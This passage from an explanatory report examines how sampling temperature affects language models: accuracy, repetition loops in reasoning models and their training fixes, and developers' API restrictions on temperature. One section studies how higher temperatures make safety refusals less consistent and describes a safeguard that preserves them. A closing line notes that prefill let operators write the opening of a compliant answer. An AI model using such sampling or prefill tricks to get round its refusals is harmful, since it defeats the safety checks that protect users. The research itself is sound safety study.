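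Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) sampled much more densely in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drawing 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models that included gpt-oss-20b. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. On questions that greedy decoding solves, the success rate starts at 100% and falls as the temperature rises. On questions it fails, the success rate starts at zero, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Average accuracy can look flat because losses on the first group offset gains on the second.

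They also calculated the best mixture of temperatures for each number of attempts, which beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they compared the mixture with a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts. An operator who samples many responses therefore has good reason to adjust the temperature, but usually little need for a mixture. A developer who recommends one value can't know how many attempts each operator will make.

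### Refusals become less consistent

Temperature also affects whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each. Another language model classified the responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

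The classification changed between seeds for 5 to 12% of requests at a temperature of 0, depending on the model, and for 13 to 24% at 1.0. The classifier's mistakes account for some of these changes, and even greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable. Decisions varied most on requests where it is unclear what counts as harmful, especially requests for copyrighted text.

The models did not become steadily more compliant as the temperature rose. Full compliance was lowest at 1.0, at 3%, although Larsen suggests that this may reflect less coherent responses rather than safer ones. Temperature had a clearer effect on consistency, so a safety test that samples one response at a temperature of 0 is a poor guide to how a service running at 1.0 will behave.

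The effect also depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared harmfulness scores at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, averaged over five random seeds. Llama-based models always had higher average scores at 0.7, while Mistral-based models showed no clear difference.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, at temperatures up to 2.0, far from the usual settings. At 2.0, the models still refused 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding (84 to 98% across models). About half of the test prompts deserved an answer, so some of the lost refusals may have been unnecessary.

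Howard and colleagues also built a safeguard that first checks whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. If so, the system returns that refusal. Otherwise, it samples at the operator's temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2 to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. A service could let operators raise the temperature and still keep nearly all of the model's usual refusals.

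## Why reasoning models repeat themselves at low temperature

At low temperatures, reasoning models often repeat the same text until they reach the length limit. This is the best-documented failure outside the recommended settings, and DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 partly to prevent it. Either these models need randomness to work properly, or randomness hides a fault that better training could remove.

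### How researchers detect a loop

Some repetition is harmless, since a mathematical solution may use the same expression a dozen times. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore count a response as looping only if it contains the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, at least 20 times. When they tried a looser test, runs of 10 units appearing 10 times, the looping rate of one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49% under greedy decoding. They read responses that only the looser test had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms.

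A strict test for repetition can also miss a model that repeats itself in slightly different words. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model whose reasoning at low temperature kept returning to the same place without repeating exactly.

### Smaller models and harder problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Each model kept its default top-p and top-k, and there was no repetition penalty. These are the looping rates under greedy decoding:

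| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14B | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 45% |

Every model looped less often as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more. The two OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, meaning their developers trained them on its output. The smaller student looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher barely looped.

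Models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared greedy responses to the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 models were the exception. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it. This kind of loop was more common on problems they could solve.

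Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. This was the first sign that raising the temperature might reduce looping without fixing its cause.

### Avoiding the hard step

To study the causes, Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle in which they knew the correct probability of every step. A start point leads to a junction, where five separate paths branch off, one of which ends at the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out a walk to the goal. Only the choice at the junction is hard, because everywhere else there is one way forward.

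The training examples were random walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. This imitates a chain of reasoning that sometimes makes progress and sometimes starts again. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would always move forward under greedy decoding.

Now suppose the model can't distinguish the correct path from the other four. The best it can do is split the 0.7 evenly, which gives each path 0.14. Returning to the start is easy to learn, so it keeps its probability of 0.3 and becomes the most likely step. Greedy decoding therefore goes back to the start, forward to the junction, and back to the start again. In general, if a model can't identify the correct step among n candidates that share a total probability of 1 − p, each candidate gets (1 − p)/n, while an easy step keeps its probability p. Pipis and colleagues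 call the result risk aversion.

With these probabilities, the chance of returning to the start from the junction is 100% under greedy decoding, 90% at T = 0.2, 48% at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 1. A higher temperature makes the model return less often, but it doesn't help the model choose the right path.

Pipis and colleagues then trained a real network with 85 million parameters on the puzzle. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. At higher temperatures, it did about as well as chance. These figures come from a corrected version, which they retrained after a reader found an error in how they had padded the training data.

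The network did better when the training walks sometimes took a wrong path and came back. Trained on these walks, it reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1. But its own walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, so the randomness reduced the looping, but the model still hadn't learned which path to take.

The puzzle also reproduced the effects of difficulty and model size. With shorter paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, the 12-layer network stopped looping. When the short-path puzzle had more possible labels, the 12-layer network still didn't loop under greedy decoding, but a 2-layer network went back from the junction to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer network did so about 53 times.

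Something similar happened on a real AIME problem about pairing twelve letters into six alphabetised words. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did.

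They also sampled 50 continuations from each model and used GPT-5 to judge whether each contained a useful insight. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found insights in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At 1.0, the counts were 8 and 32. The higher temperature helped the student, but it remained far behind the teacher, which had better probabilities.

### Repeating the same mistake

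A model can also loop when its errors are tiny. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2 every time it reached the junction.

The trained network gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, but some were slightly more likely than others. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely path, however small the difference. If one path has a probability of 0.22 and four others have 0.195 each, greedy decoding takes the first path every time. Sampling takes it 22% of the time at T = 1 and only 31% of the time at T = 0.2.

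This causes a loop only if the preferred path stays the same between visits to the junction. The errors were correlated over time, with the network's first choice staying the same on 80% of consecutive visits and its second choice on 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so its persistence suggests that the network wasn't simply copying its own earlier moves.

Under greedy decoding, the network visited its most-used path an average of 11.8 times per walk and reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles. At every positive temperature tested, visits fell to about 2 per walk and accuracy rose to about 99%. At T = 1, its walks were also about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 tokens versus 29.9).

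Pipis and colleagues find randomness a reasonable remedy for repetition when the model's probabilities are nearly right. If the probabilities are badly wrong, randomness is only a stopgap, because it gets the model out of the loop but leaves its reasoning wandering.

Changing the training data also stopped the repetition in this puzzle, without random sampling. In a further set of training walks, the probability of choosing any path already visited was 0.1 lower. The network trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle. Its training data were still random, so learning from random text doesn't by itself make a model depend on random sampling.

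### Why a loop is hard to leave

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined models as they began to loop. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 started repeating itself, entropy fell abruptly to nearly zero and the probability of the most likely token jumped. The model's internal state also became almost identical from one repetition to the next.

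Before a model repeats whole sentences, it tends to restate the same ideas in different words, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal state to spot this stage. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76% of loops before they began, on average at least 36 sentences ahead. It also raised a false alarm on 24 to 34% of normal responses.

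One explanation for why loops persist is how attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, is distributed. Attention concentrates on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetitions, they make another repetition more likely, and each new repetition adds more of the same text.

Very little repetitive text in the training data may be enough to produce this effect. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every 1,000 training walks in their risk-aversion puzzle with an endless loop. The network behaved normally at first, but its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without exploratory walks in the training data, the average number of returns at T = 0.2 rose from about 6 to 34.

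A repetition loop can become permanent under top-p sampling, but not under temperature alone, which leaves every other token some probability. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) show that once the repeated token's probability reaches the top-p value, the sampler discards every alternative. If this holds at every point in the loop, the model can't leave it. They had eleven models process passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, while none were locked without truncation.

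If the software applies temperature before top-p, a low temperature makes it easier for top-p to lock in a token by excluding all others. At R1's recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, this happens once the token's original probability reaches about 0.85. These settings make loops less likely to begin, but the top-p value can prevent a model from leaving a loop once it has started.

Even a good teacher model may not escape a loop that another model has started. In an experiment reported in *Mismatch Matters* (2026), the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continued a student's repetitive responses from a point 200 tokens after the repetition began. It kept repeating in 93% of cases. Much of a teacher's advantage may therefore come from not starting loops.

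### Loops that survive a higher temperature

Duan and colleagues also built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others are puzzles that require tracking many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. They count two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, the model keeps repeating the same sentence or group of sentences.

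They tested 12 open reasoning models at three settings. The table gives the share of LoopBench responses with either kind of loop for seven of them:

| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62% | 22% | 25% |
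| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

Looping usually fell as the temperature rose, but every model still looped sometimes, and Phi-4-reasoning looped more at 1.0 than at 0.6. The comparison doesn't isolate temperature, because top-k also rose from 5 to 15 to 30 across the settings and top-p changed slightly. All the runs used a mild repetition penalty, so the looping rates might have been higher without it.

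Most of the loops that remained at higher temperatures were numerical. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statement loops fell from 61% of responses at the lowest temperature to 4% at the highest, while numerical loops fell only from 31% to 15%. Numerical loops were also common in models not trained in long reasoning, so they probably have a different cause.

Some of the repetitive outputs may be correct answers. One printed example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a model that followed the instructions would write 700 zeros after the decimal point and fail the test. Statement loops are better evidence about reasoning, and a higher temperature removes most of these loops.

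Hosted models looped less. With reasoning on and each company's default settings, the rate was 5% for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% for DeepSeek's model, and 15 to 23% for models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Nearly all of these loops were numerical, though about a fifth of Xiaomi's were statement loops. The researchers didn't vary the settings, so these rates can't show how much of the difference is due to temperature.

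Low temperatures may affect hosted models too. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of writing code for 3D models, Gemini 3 Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per task at temperature 0, a sharp increase from higher temperatures. The increase was mild for the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Looping would explain this, but token counts alone can't confirm it.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's comparison mixes model families with very different training. Among the Qwen models distilled from R1, the looping rate at T = 0.1 still fell with size, from 92% at 7 billion parameters to 76% at 14 billion and 67% at 32 billion. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is small and distilled but looped less than QwQ-32B, so good training can apparently outweigh size.

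### Is the randomness needed, or is it a patch?

A reasoning model may loop at low temperature because it needs the randomness it was trained with. Alternatively, looping may be a defect of imperfect learning that randomness masks. Both explanations predict that a model will loop when an operator lowers the temperature, so looping rates alone can't show which is right.

The teacher, QwQ-32B, loops in only 4% of greedy responses to AIME problems, even though it was trained by reinforcement learning on sampled text and so, on the first explanation, should depend on randomness. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make a model loop whenever randomness is removed, although QwQ-32B does loop much more often on LoopBench at T = 0.1.

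The comparison is strong evidence for the second reading. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would have the same most likely token at every step, so greedy decoding would give the same responses and the same few loops. This is true even if the teacher had written its text at a temperature other than 1, because temperature doesn't change which token is most likely. Most of the smaller student's 30% must therefore come from differences between its probabilities and the teacher's.

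The comparison doesn't show that anyone could remove those differences. The student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, and Pipis and colleagues accept that limited capacity makes some errors inevitable. A very small model might always benefit from some randomness on problems too hard for it.

The first reading is also partly right. Reinforcement learning scores only the text the sampler draws. If a model loops at temperature 0 but almost never at 1, rollouts at 1 will contain hardly any loops for training to penalise. This may be why the two Phi-4 models loop at nearly the same rate, even though one had some extra reinforcement learning. If so, the training sampler affects which defects survive, although the defects come from imperfect learning.

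If looping is a defect, a developer should be able to train it away, and Liquid AI, which makes small models, appears to have done so. In *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the company describes generating five sampled responses and one greedy response to each prompt, then training the model to avoid any that looped. It also penalised repetition early in reinforcement learning. The looping rate on its test prompts fell from 15.0% before these two steps to 4.3% after the first and 0.4% after the second. The model card, *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, recommends a temperature of 0.05, which is almost greedy, and a slight repetition penalty.

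Liquid AI later developed a more targeted method, described in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. The method finds the token at which a model begins to repeat itself and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens at that point. This reduced looping in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%.

After this training, the model scored best at temperatures near 0 and got worse near 1. An early 2.6-billion-parameter version of one of Liquid AI's own models showed the same pattern. The company concludes that higher temperatures may have looked better for reasoning mainly because they prevented loops. If so, looping causes some of the accuracy loss in small reasoning models at low temperatures.

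This is the best evidence that randomness compensates for a problem in the weights, because changing the weights removes the need for a high temperature. The evidence comes from a developer's tests of its own method on small models, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model the size of R1. But other developers have adopted the method. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-language models with up to 375 billion parameters, includes it as a separate stage before reinforcement learning.

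Beam search can also stop loops without randomness or retraining. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, used it in a system that explains banking software. It eliminated the repetition only when they set the search to stop as soon as it had enough complete candidates. They didn't test it on long reasoning, so it may not work there.

The evidence therefore favours the second reading, at least for statement loops in small and medium-sized models. An operator still has to work with the weights as they are. Setting the temperature to 0 is a bad idea for a model such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B whichever reading is right, but it is close to what Liquid AI recommends for its 1.2-billion-parameter model.

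## Hosted models that refuse or ignore temperature changes

An operator who downloads a model's weights can run it at any temperature, whatever the developer recommends, but one who uses an API can choose only the settings that the service accepts. Since late 2024, several large developers have narrowed that choice for their reasoning models.

Developers discourage or prevent temperature changes in four ways. Some advise operators to leave the setting alone. Some services accept a temperature and then ignore it. Others reject the request with an error, usually HTTP 400, the standard code for an invalid request. A few accept a new temperature only in certain modes, such as when the model isn't reasoning. Operators notice an error at once, but if a service ignores the value, their records will show a temperature that the model never ran at.

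The table shows how developers' own services treated a changed temperature around the time each model launched.

| Date | Model | Changed temperature |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Error |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Ignored |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Error if extended thinking is on |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Error |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Applied, against Google's advice |
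| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Applied at effort "none", otherwise an error |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Error |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Error |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error |

### OpenAI ties the setting to reasoning effort

OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini accepted only the default temperature of 1. A request to o3-mini that explicitly set temperature and top-p to 1 succeeded, so requests could include these parameters if they kept the default values. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had the same restriction in August 2025. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who had compiled a table of 22 models noted that reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters. The table also includes gpt-5-chat-latest, a non-reasoning model in spite of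 its GPT-5 name, which did accept them.

OpenAI partly restored control over temperature with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept temperature, top-p and logprobs (an option that returns token probabilities) when reasoning effort is set to "none". At any other effort, a request that includes one of these parameters returns an error. Both models default to "none", so operators can set a temperature unless they turn on reasoning.

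Under this rule, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when reasoning is set to "none" but not when it is set to "low". This comparison is more informative than one between GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature, and o3, which doesn't, because those models also differ in their weights, training and age. GPT-5.4 presumably uses the same weights at both settings. The obvious difference is the reasoning, so something that comes with reasoning probably explains the restriction. OpenAI's software can evidently apply a temperature to this model, and OpenAI doesn't generally object to customers choosing one.

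The comparison is also evidence against the strong claim that a model works only at the temperature used in training. If GPT-5.4 uses the same weights in both modes, reinforcement learning also shaped the weights used at "none". If those weights failed at other temperatures, OpenAI would have little reason to let operators change the temperature in either mode.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because a small risk of error per token matters much more in a long chain of reasoning than in a short answer.

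Still, the comparison can't separate the effects of training from everything else that changes when reasoning is on. OpenAI blocks access to logprobs under exactly the same condition as it blocks temperature changes, but reading logprobs can't make a model reason worse. At least the restriction on logprobs must therefore have some purpose other than protecting output quality.

The temperature restriction doesn't cover every kind of reasoning. When GPT-5.4's reasoning effort is set to "none", OpenAI suggests prompting the model to think carefully and outline its steps before answering. The model then reasons in the visible answer, so the operator's temperature applies to that reasoning too.

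An operator can run into the rule by switching models, even without changing the temperature. In another forum thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a customer pointed out that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature in a request that doesn't specify effort, while GPT-5.5 doesn't, because the two models have different default efforts.

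The rule carried over to the next generation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature and top-p unless the effort is "none", a level that GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only "low" to "max" for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the guide, so operators can't change its temperature. They can't change it on GPT-6.1 Sol either, so an operator who moves to that model from its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, loses the setting.

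OpenAI's guide doesn't mention the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. That model probably keeps GPT-6 Astra's effort levels, and if so, operators can't change its temperature either.

### Anthropic closes whole models

When Anthropic introduced extended thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, operators could not change the temperature or top-k while using it. At that point, they could still set the temperature with extended thinking off.

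In October 2025, Anthropic also told customers moving to Claude Haiku 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both, in ordinary requests, because setting both would return an error. OpenAI had long recommended setting only one.

The larger change came with Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention "API breaking changes" at its launch, and the entry for Opus 4.8 six weeks later states that both models return a 400 error for a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The same restriction applied to Sonnet 5 from June 30, and Anthropic also lists it for Opus 5 and Fable 5. On October 7, Anthropic extended it to Haiku, its line of small models for fast, high-volume work, with Haiku 5.5.

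Anthropic's rule applies whether or not the model is reasoning, unlike OpenAI's. Anthropic tells customers how to turn thinking off on Sonnet 5, then tells them to remove the sampling parameters, with no exception for requests without thinking. The reasons for the restriction therefore can't apply only to long reasoning, unless Anthropic found one rule easier to maintain than two.

Anthropic's phrase "non-default value" doesn't specify which values still work. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and its page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the exact rules. Temperature must be 1.0 or absent, top-p must be 0.99 or absent, a request can't set both, and top-k isn't available. Old software that always sends a temperature of 1.0 will keep working if it doesn't also set top-p.

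If the sampler really uses the 0.99 value, Fable 5.1 never draws the least likely tokens, which could number in the tens of thousands at a step. However, a service can accept a value for compatibility without using it, so the value is only a hint about how the model samples.

For the newest model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* again tells operators to omit all three sampling parameters, and some values return a 400 error. Fable 5.2 also reasons on every request, at one of five effort levels, so a rule like OpenAI's would never let operators change the temperature.

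Some older Claude models still allow changes. In early November, Anthropic still described what happens when a request to Sonnet 4.6 sets a non-default temperature. But fewer of these models remain available. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June and Opus 4.1 in August, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30. In August it also released version 1.0 of its Python library, whose message functions no longer have the three parameters for any model.

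Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five settings that return a 400 error: sampling parameters such as temperature, a fixed budget of thinking tokens, a switch that turns thinking off entirely, a way to force the model to use a tool, and prefill, which lets the operator write the beginning of the model's reply. The last four don't change how the sampler draws a token, so the refusal of a new temperature is weaker evidence that the model depends on particular sampling settings than it would be if Anthropic had removed only that control.

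The same model can also appear to have different rules when an operator reaches it through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many developers, ignores the sampling parameters for Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error.

### Google moves from advice to ignoring the values

Google at first advised against changing the temperature but still applied the values it received. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it strongly advised operators to keep the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance on difficult mathematics and reasoning. *3DCodeBench* found that Gemini 3 Flash Lite used far more reasoning tokens at temperature 0, which would be hard to explain if Google had been ignoring the setting.

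Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July 2026. In its migration guide, Google says the API ignores these parameters and tells customers to remove them from all requests. Future model generations will return a 400 error if a request includes them. Google stopped accepting prefill at the same time, and requests that use it already return an error.

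Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* adds that frequency and presence penalties return an error as well. A request that sets the temperature to 0.2, by contrast, succeeds but runs at whatever temperature Google has chosen.

Operators can test whether a service ignores the temperature setting by sending the same short request many times at temperature 0. Suppose a reply begins with token A 67% of the time at temperature 1. If the service applied the requested 0, 20 replies would almost certainly all begin with A. If it sampled at 1 instead, the chance of 20 As in a row would be roughly 1 in 3,000. The test doesn't work if the probability of A is already close to 100% at temperature 1, because the replies would then look the same at either setting.

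Google's guide applies the changes to "all future Gemini model releases", which should include Gemini 4. Gemini 4 should therefore either ignore a temperature setting or reject the request. Google's timetable suggests it will reject the request, because Gemini 4 is a new generation.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI

DeepSeek ignored temperature settings well before Google did. When it opened R1 to API customers in January 2025, it told them that the service would accept temperature and top-p values to keep existing software working, but that they would have no effect. Requests for logprobs returned an error. DeepSeek published R1's weights at the same time, so anyone could run the same model elsewhere at a different setting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers don't have this option with the models described above.

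Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was unusually open about its fixed values. Its hosted Kimi K2.5 used the same weights with thinking on or off, but ran at a temperature of 1.0 with thinking on and 0.6 with it off. Any other value returned an error.

xAI has been more permissive. Its reasoning models reject frequency and presence penalties but accept a temperature, as Grok-4.1 did in Salah and Muneer's test. Temperature may matter little for their problems, but a service that ignored the setting would also have produced nearly identical scores. Anyone who tests a hosted model at several temperatures should first check that the temperature does something.

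### What operators get instead

Developers who don't let operators change the temperature usually point them to an effort setting, written instructions or structured output instead. These are useful, but none directly controls how random the sampling is, as temperature does.

A developer can build an effort setting by including the effort level in the text the model reads and training the model to reason for longer or shorter accordingly. If e is the effort level and h is the text so far, the next-token probabilities are then

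p = softmax(z(h, e) / T)

The effort setting changes the logits z, mainly by making the model more or less likely to stop reasoning. The temperature T then divides those logits. Raising the effort makes the model sample more tokens, but T still controls how random each choice of token is.

Google Cloud nevertheless recommends the thinking level, its name for effort, as a way to control determinism. This can help with questions that have one right answer. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time at low effort and 95% of the time at high effort, and its wrong answers never match. Two runs would agree 49% of the time at low effort and about 90% at high effort. But if the task is to invent a name for a café, there is no particular reason to expect more reasoning to produce the same name twice.

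Higher effort also makes a request more expensive, while temperature doesn't directly affect the price. Fable 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens, including reasoning tokens, so 20,000 extra reasoning tokens add $0.80 to a request.

Like temperatures, effort levels don't carry over reliably from one model to another. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, and its default is "medium", where Opus 5's was "high". Anthropic advises operators to test the levels again instead of reusing their old setting.

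When temperature isn't available, OpenAI suggests two other controls for "similar results": verbosity, which makes answers longer or shorter, and a limit on output tokens. Neither affects how random the text is.

Written instructions are a closer substitute for the sampling parameters. Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules to make output more deterministic, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* tells operators to use prompting instead of the parameters. An instruction changes the text the model reads, so it can raise or lower any logit and even change which token is most likely. For example, "Answer with one word, yes or no" will remove most of the variation from a reply.

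But the effect of an instruction depends on how well the model follows it, which can change between versions. Anthropic found that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from thinking but didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. In the AutoDeco experiments, a request for no randomness had only a modest effect. By contrast, a temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit in any model.

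Structured output forces the reply to fit a format that the operator has defined, such as a form with named fields. At each step, the software typically discards the tokens that would break the format. Top-p also discards tokens, but based on their probability. Suppose a field allows only "approve" or "reject", and these are tokens A and B in the three-token example. The software removes C, and the model then writes "approve" 73% of the time and "reject" 27%, so the decision is still sampled even though every reply fits the format.

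Operators could once set the temperature to 0 to come close to getting the model's most likely answer every time. Combining high effort, strict instructions and a fixed format will often produce most of the same effect. This combination works less well for operators who want more variety than the default gives, because high effort and a fixed format don't spread out the probabilities. Asking for ten different versions in one request may work, but the model then writes each version with the earlier ones in its context.

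### What a refusal doesn't reveal

An operator can learn a service's rules from an error message, but very little about its sampler. If a service accepts only a temperature of 1, the number in the API would look the same whether the service uses 1 for every token, uses one temperature for the reasoning and another for the answer, or chooses a new one at each step as AutoDeco does.

With enough information, an outsider could work out the true value. Suppose an operator could see that the model gave A and B probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24 before temperature, and then counted A in 82% of many draws and B in 15%. The temperature would be the logarithm of the first pair's odds divided by the logarithm of the second's:

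T = ln(0.67 / 0.24) / ln(0.82 / 0.15) = 1.03 / 1.70 ≈ 0.6

The developers withhold the data needed for this calculation. OpenAI doesn't provide logprobs when its models reason. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Fable 5, so an operator can't count the tokens sampled there. The frequencies of visible tokens alone are not enough, because the scale of the logits is also unknown.

A model's locked temperature may differ from the temperature used in training, as R1's recommended temperature differed from both of its training temperatures. Moonshot published the temperatures at which it served Kimi K2.5, 1.0 and 0.6, but even from these values an outsider can't tell how it sampled its training rollouts.

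## Reasons for closing the setting, and what operators lost

Developers have given only brief reasons for no longer letting operators set temperature. Google links its advice on temperature to reasoning quality, Anthropic recommends written instructions instead, and some of OpenAI's customers have looked for an explanation and found none. Text watermarking, which Anthropic adopted in 2026 to comply with European law, is a separate reason for a developer to want control of the sampler.

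### What the developers have said

Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives its reason in one sentence, which says that Gemini 3's reasoning capabilities "are optimized for the default settings". Google may mean that it trained the model at those settings, which would be some reason to treat the sampler as part of the system. It may instead mean that it tried several settings on the finished model and kept the best, which would only make them a good default. Google published no measurements with the statement.

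The sentence is also a better reason to advise against custom values than to ban them. A user in the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* said that Google's API still applied operators' values to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google began ignoring the values with Gemini 3.6 Flash and gave no reason in its guide to that model.

Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives a different explanation: "The model manages its own sampling for optimal results." An ordinary language model doesn't do its own sampling, so this would be literally true only if Google had built something like AutoDeco. It could also be a loose way of saying that Google picks the value.

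Anthropic advises using prompting instead of the sampling parameters for Haiku 5.5. The *Model Migration Guide*, which circulates in a software package and appears to be Anthropic's own, calls prompting the recommended way to guide Opus 4.7 and adds that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. These points suggest that operators need the setting less than they think, but they don't explain why Anthropic removed it.

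Whether instructions steer a model better than sampling settings do depends on the job, and neither Google nor Anthropic supports its advice with a comparison of the two. Google recommended a system instruction "to ensure determinism" for Gemini 3.5 Flash, then softened this to "to improve determinism" for 3.6 Flash. The second wording is more accurate, because the sampler still draws at random from the probabilities the model produces under that instruction.

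OpenAI's customers had even less explanation for the rule on reasoning models. One wrote in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that "there is no justification to be found" for it. In another thread, *GPT-5 models*, someone asked why reasoning would make control over randomness obsolete if the model still samples each token. It's a good question, because reasoning adds more sampled tokens and so gives temperature more chances to affect the output.

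### Reasons outsiders have inferred

None of these guides mentions safety or simplicity as a reason, so both are guesses.

*[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a long complaint on Google's forum, assumes that safety was part of the motive. A fixed setting does have one safety benefit, since the developer's tests then cover the setting every customer uses. But the experiments on refusals don't strongly support a ban, because higher temperatures didn't make models steadily more compliant and an extra check preserved nearly all refusals. Safety more plausibly explains the end of prefill, which let an operator write the opening of a compliant answer.

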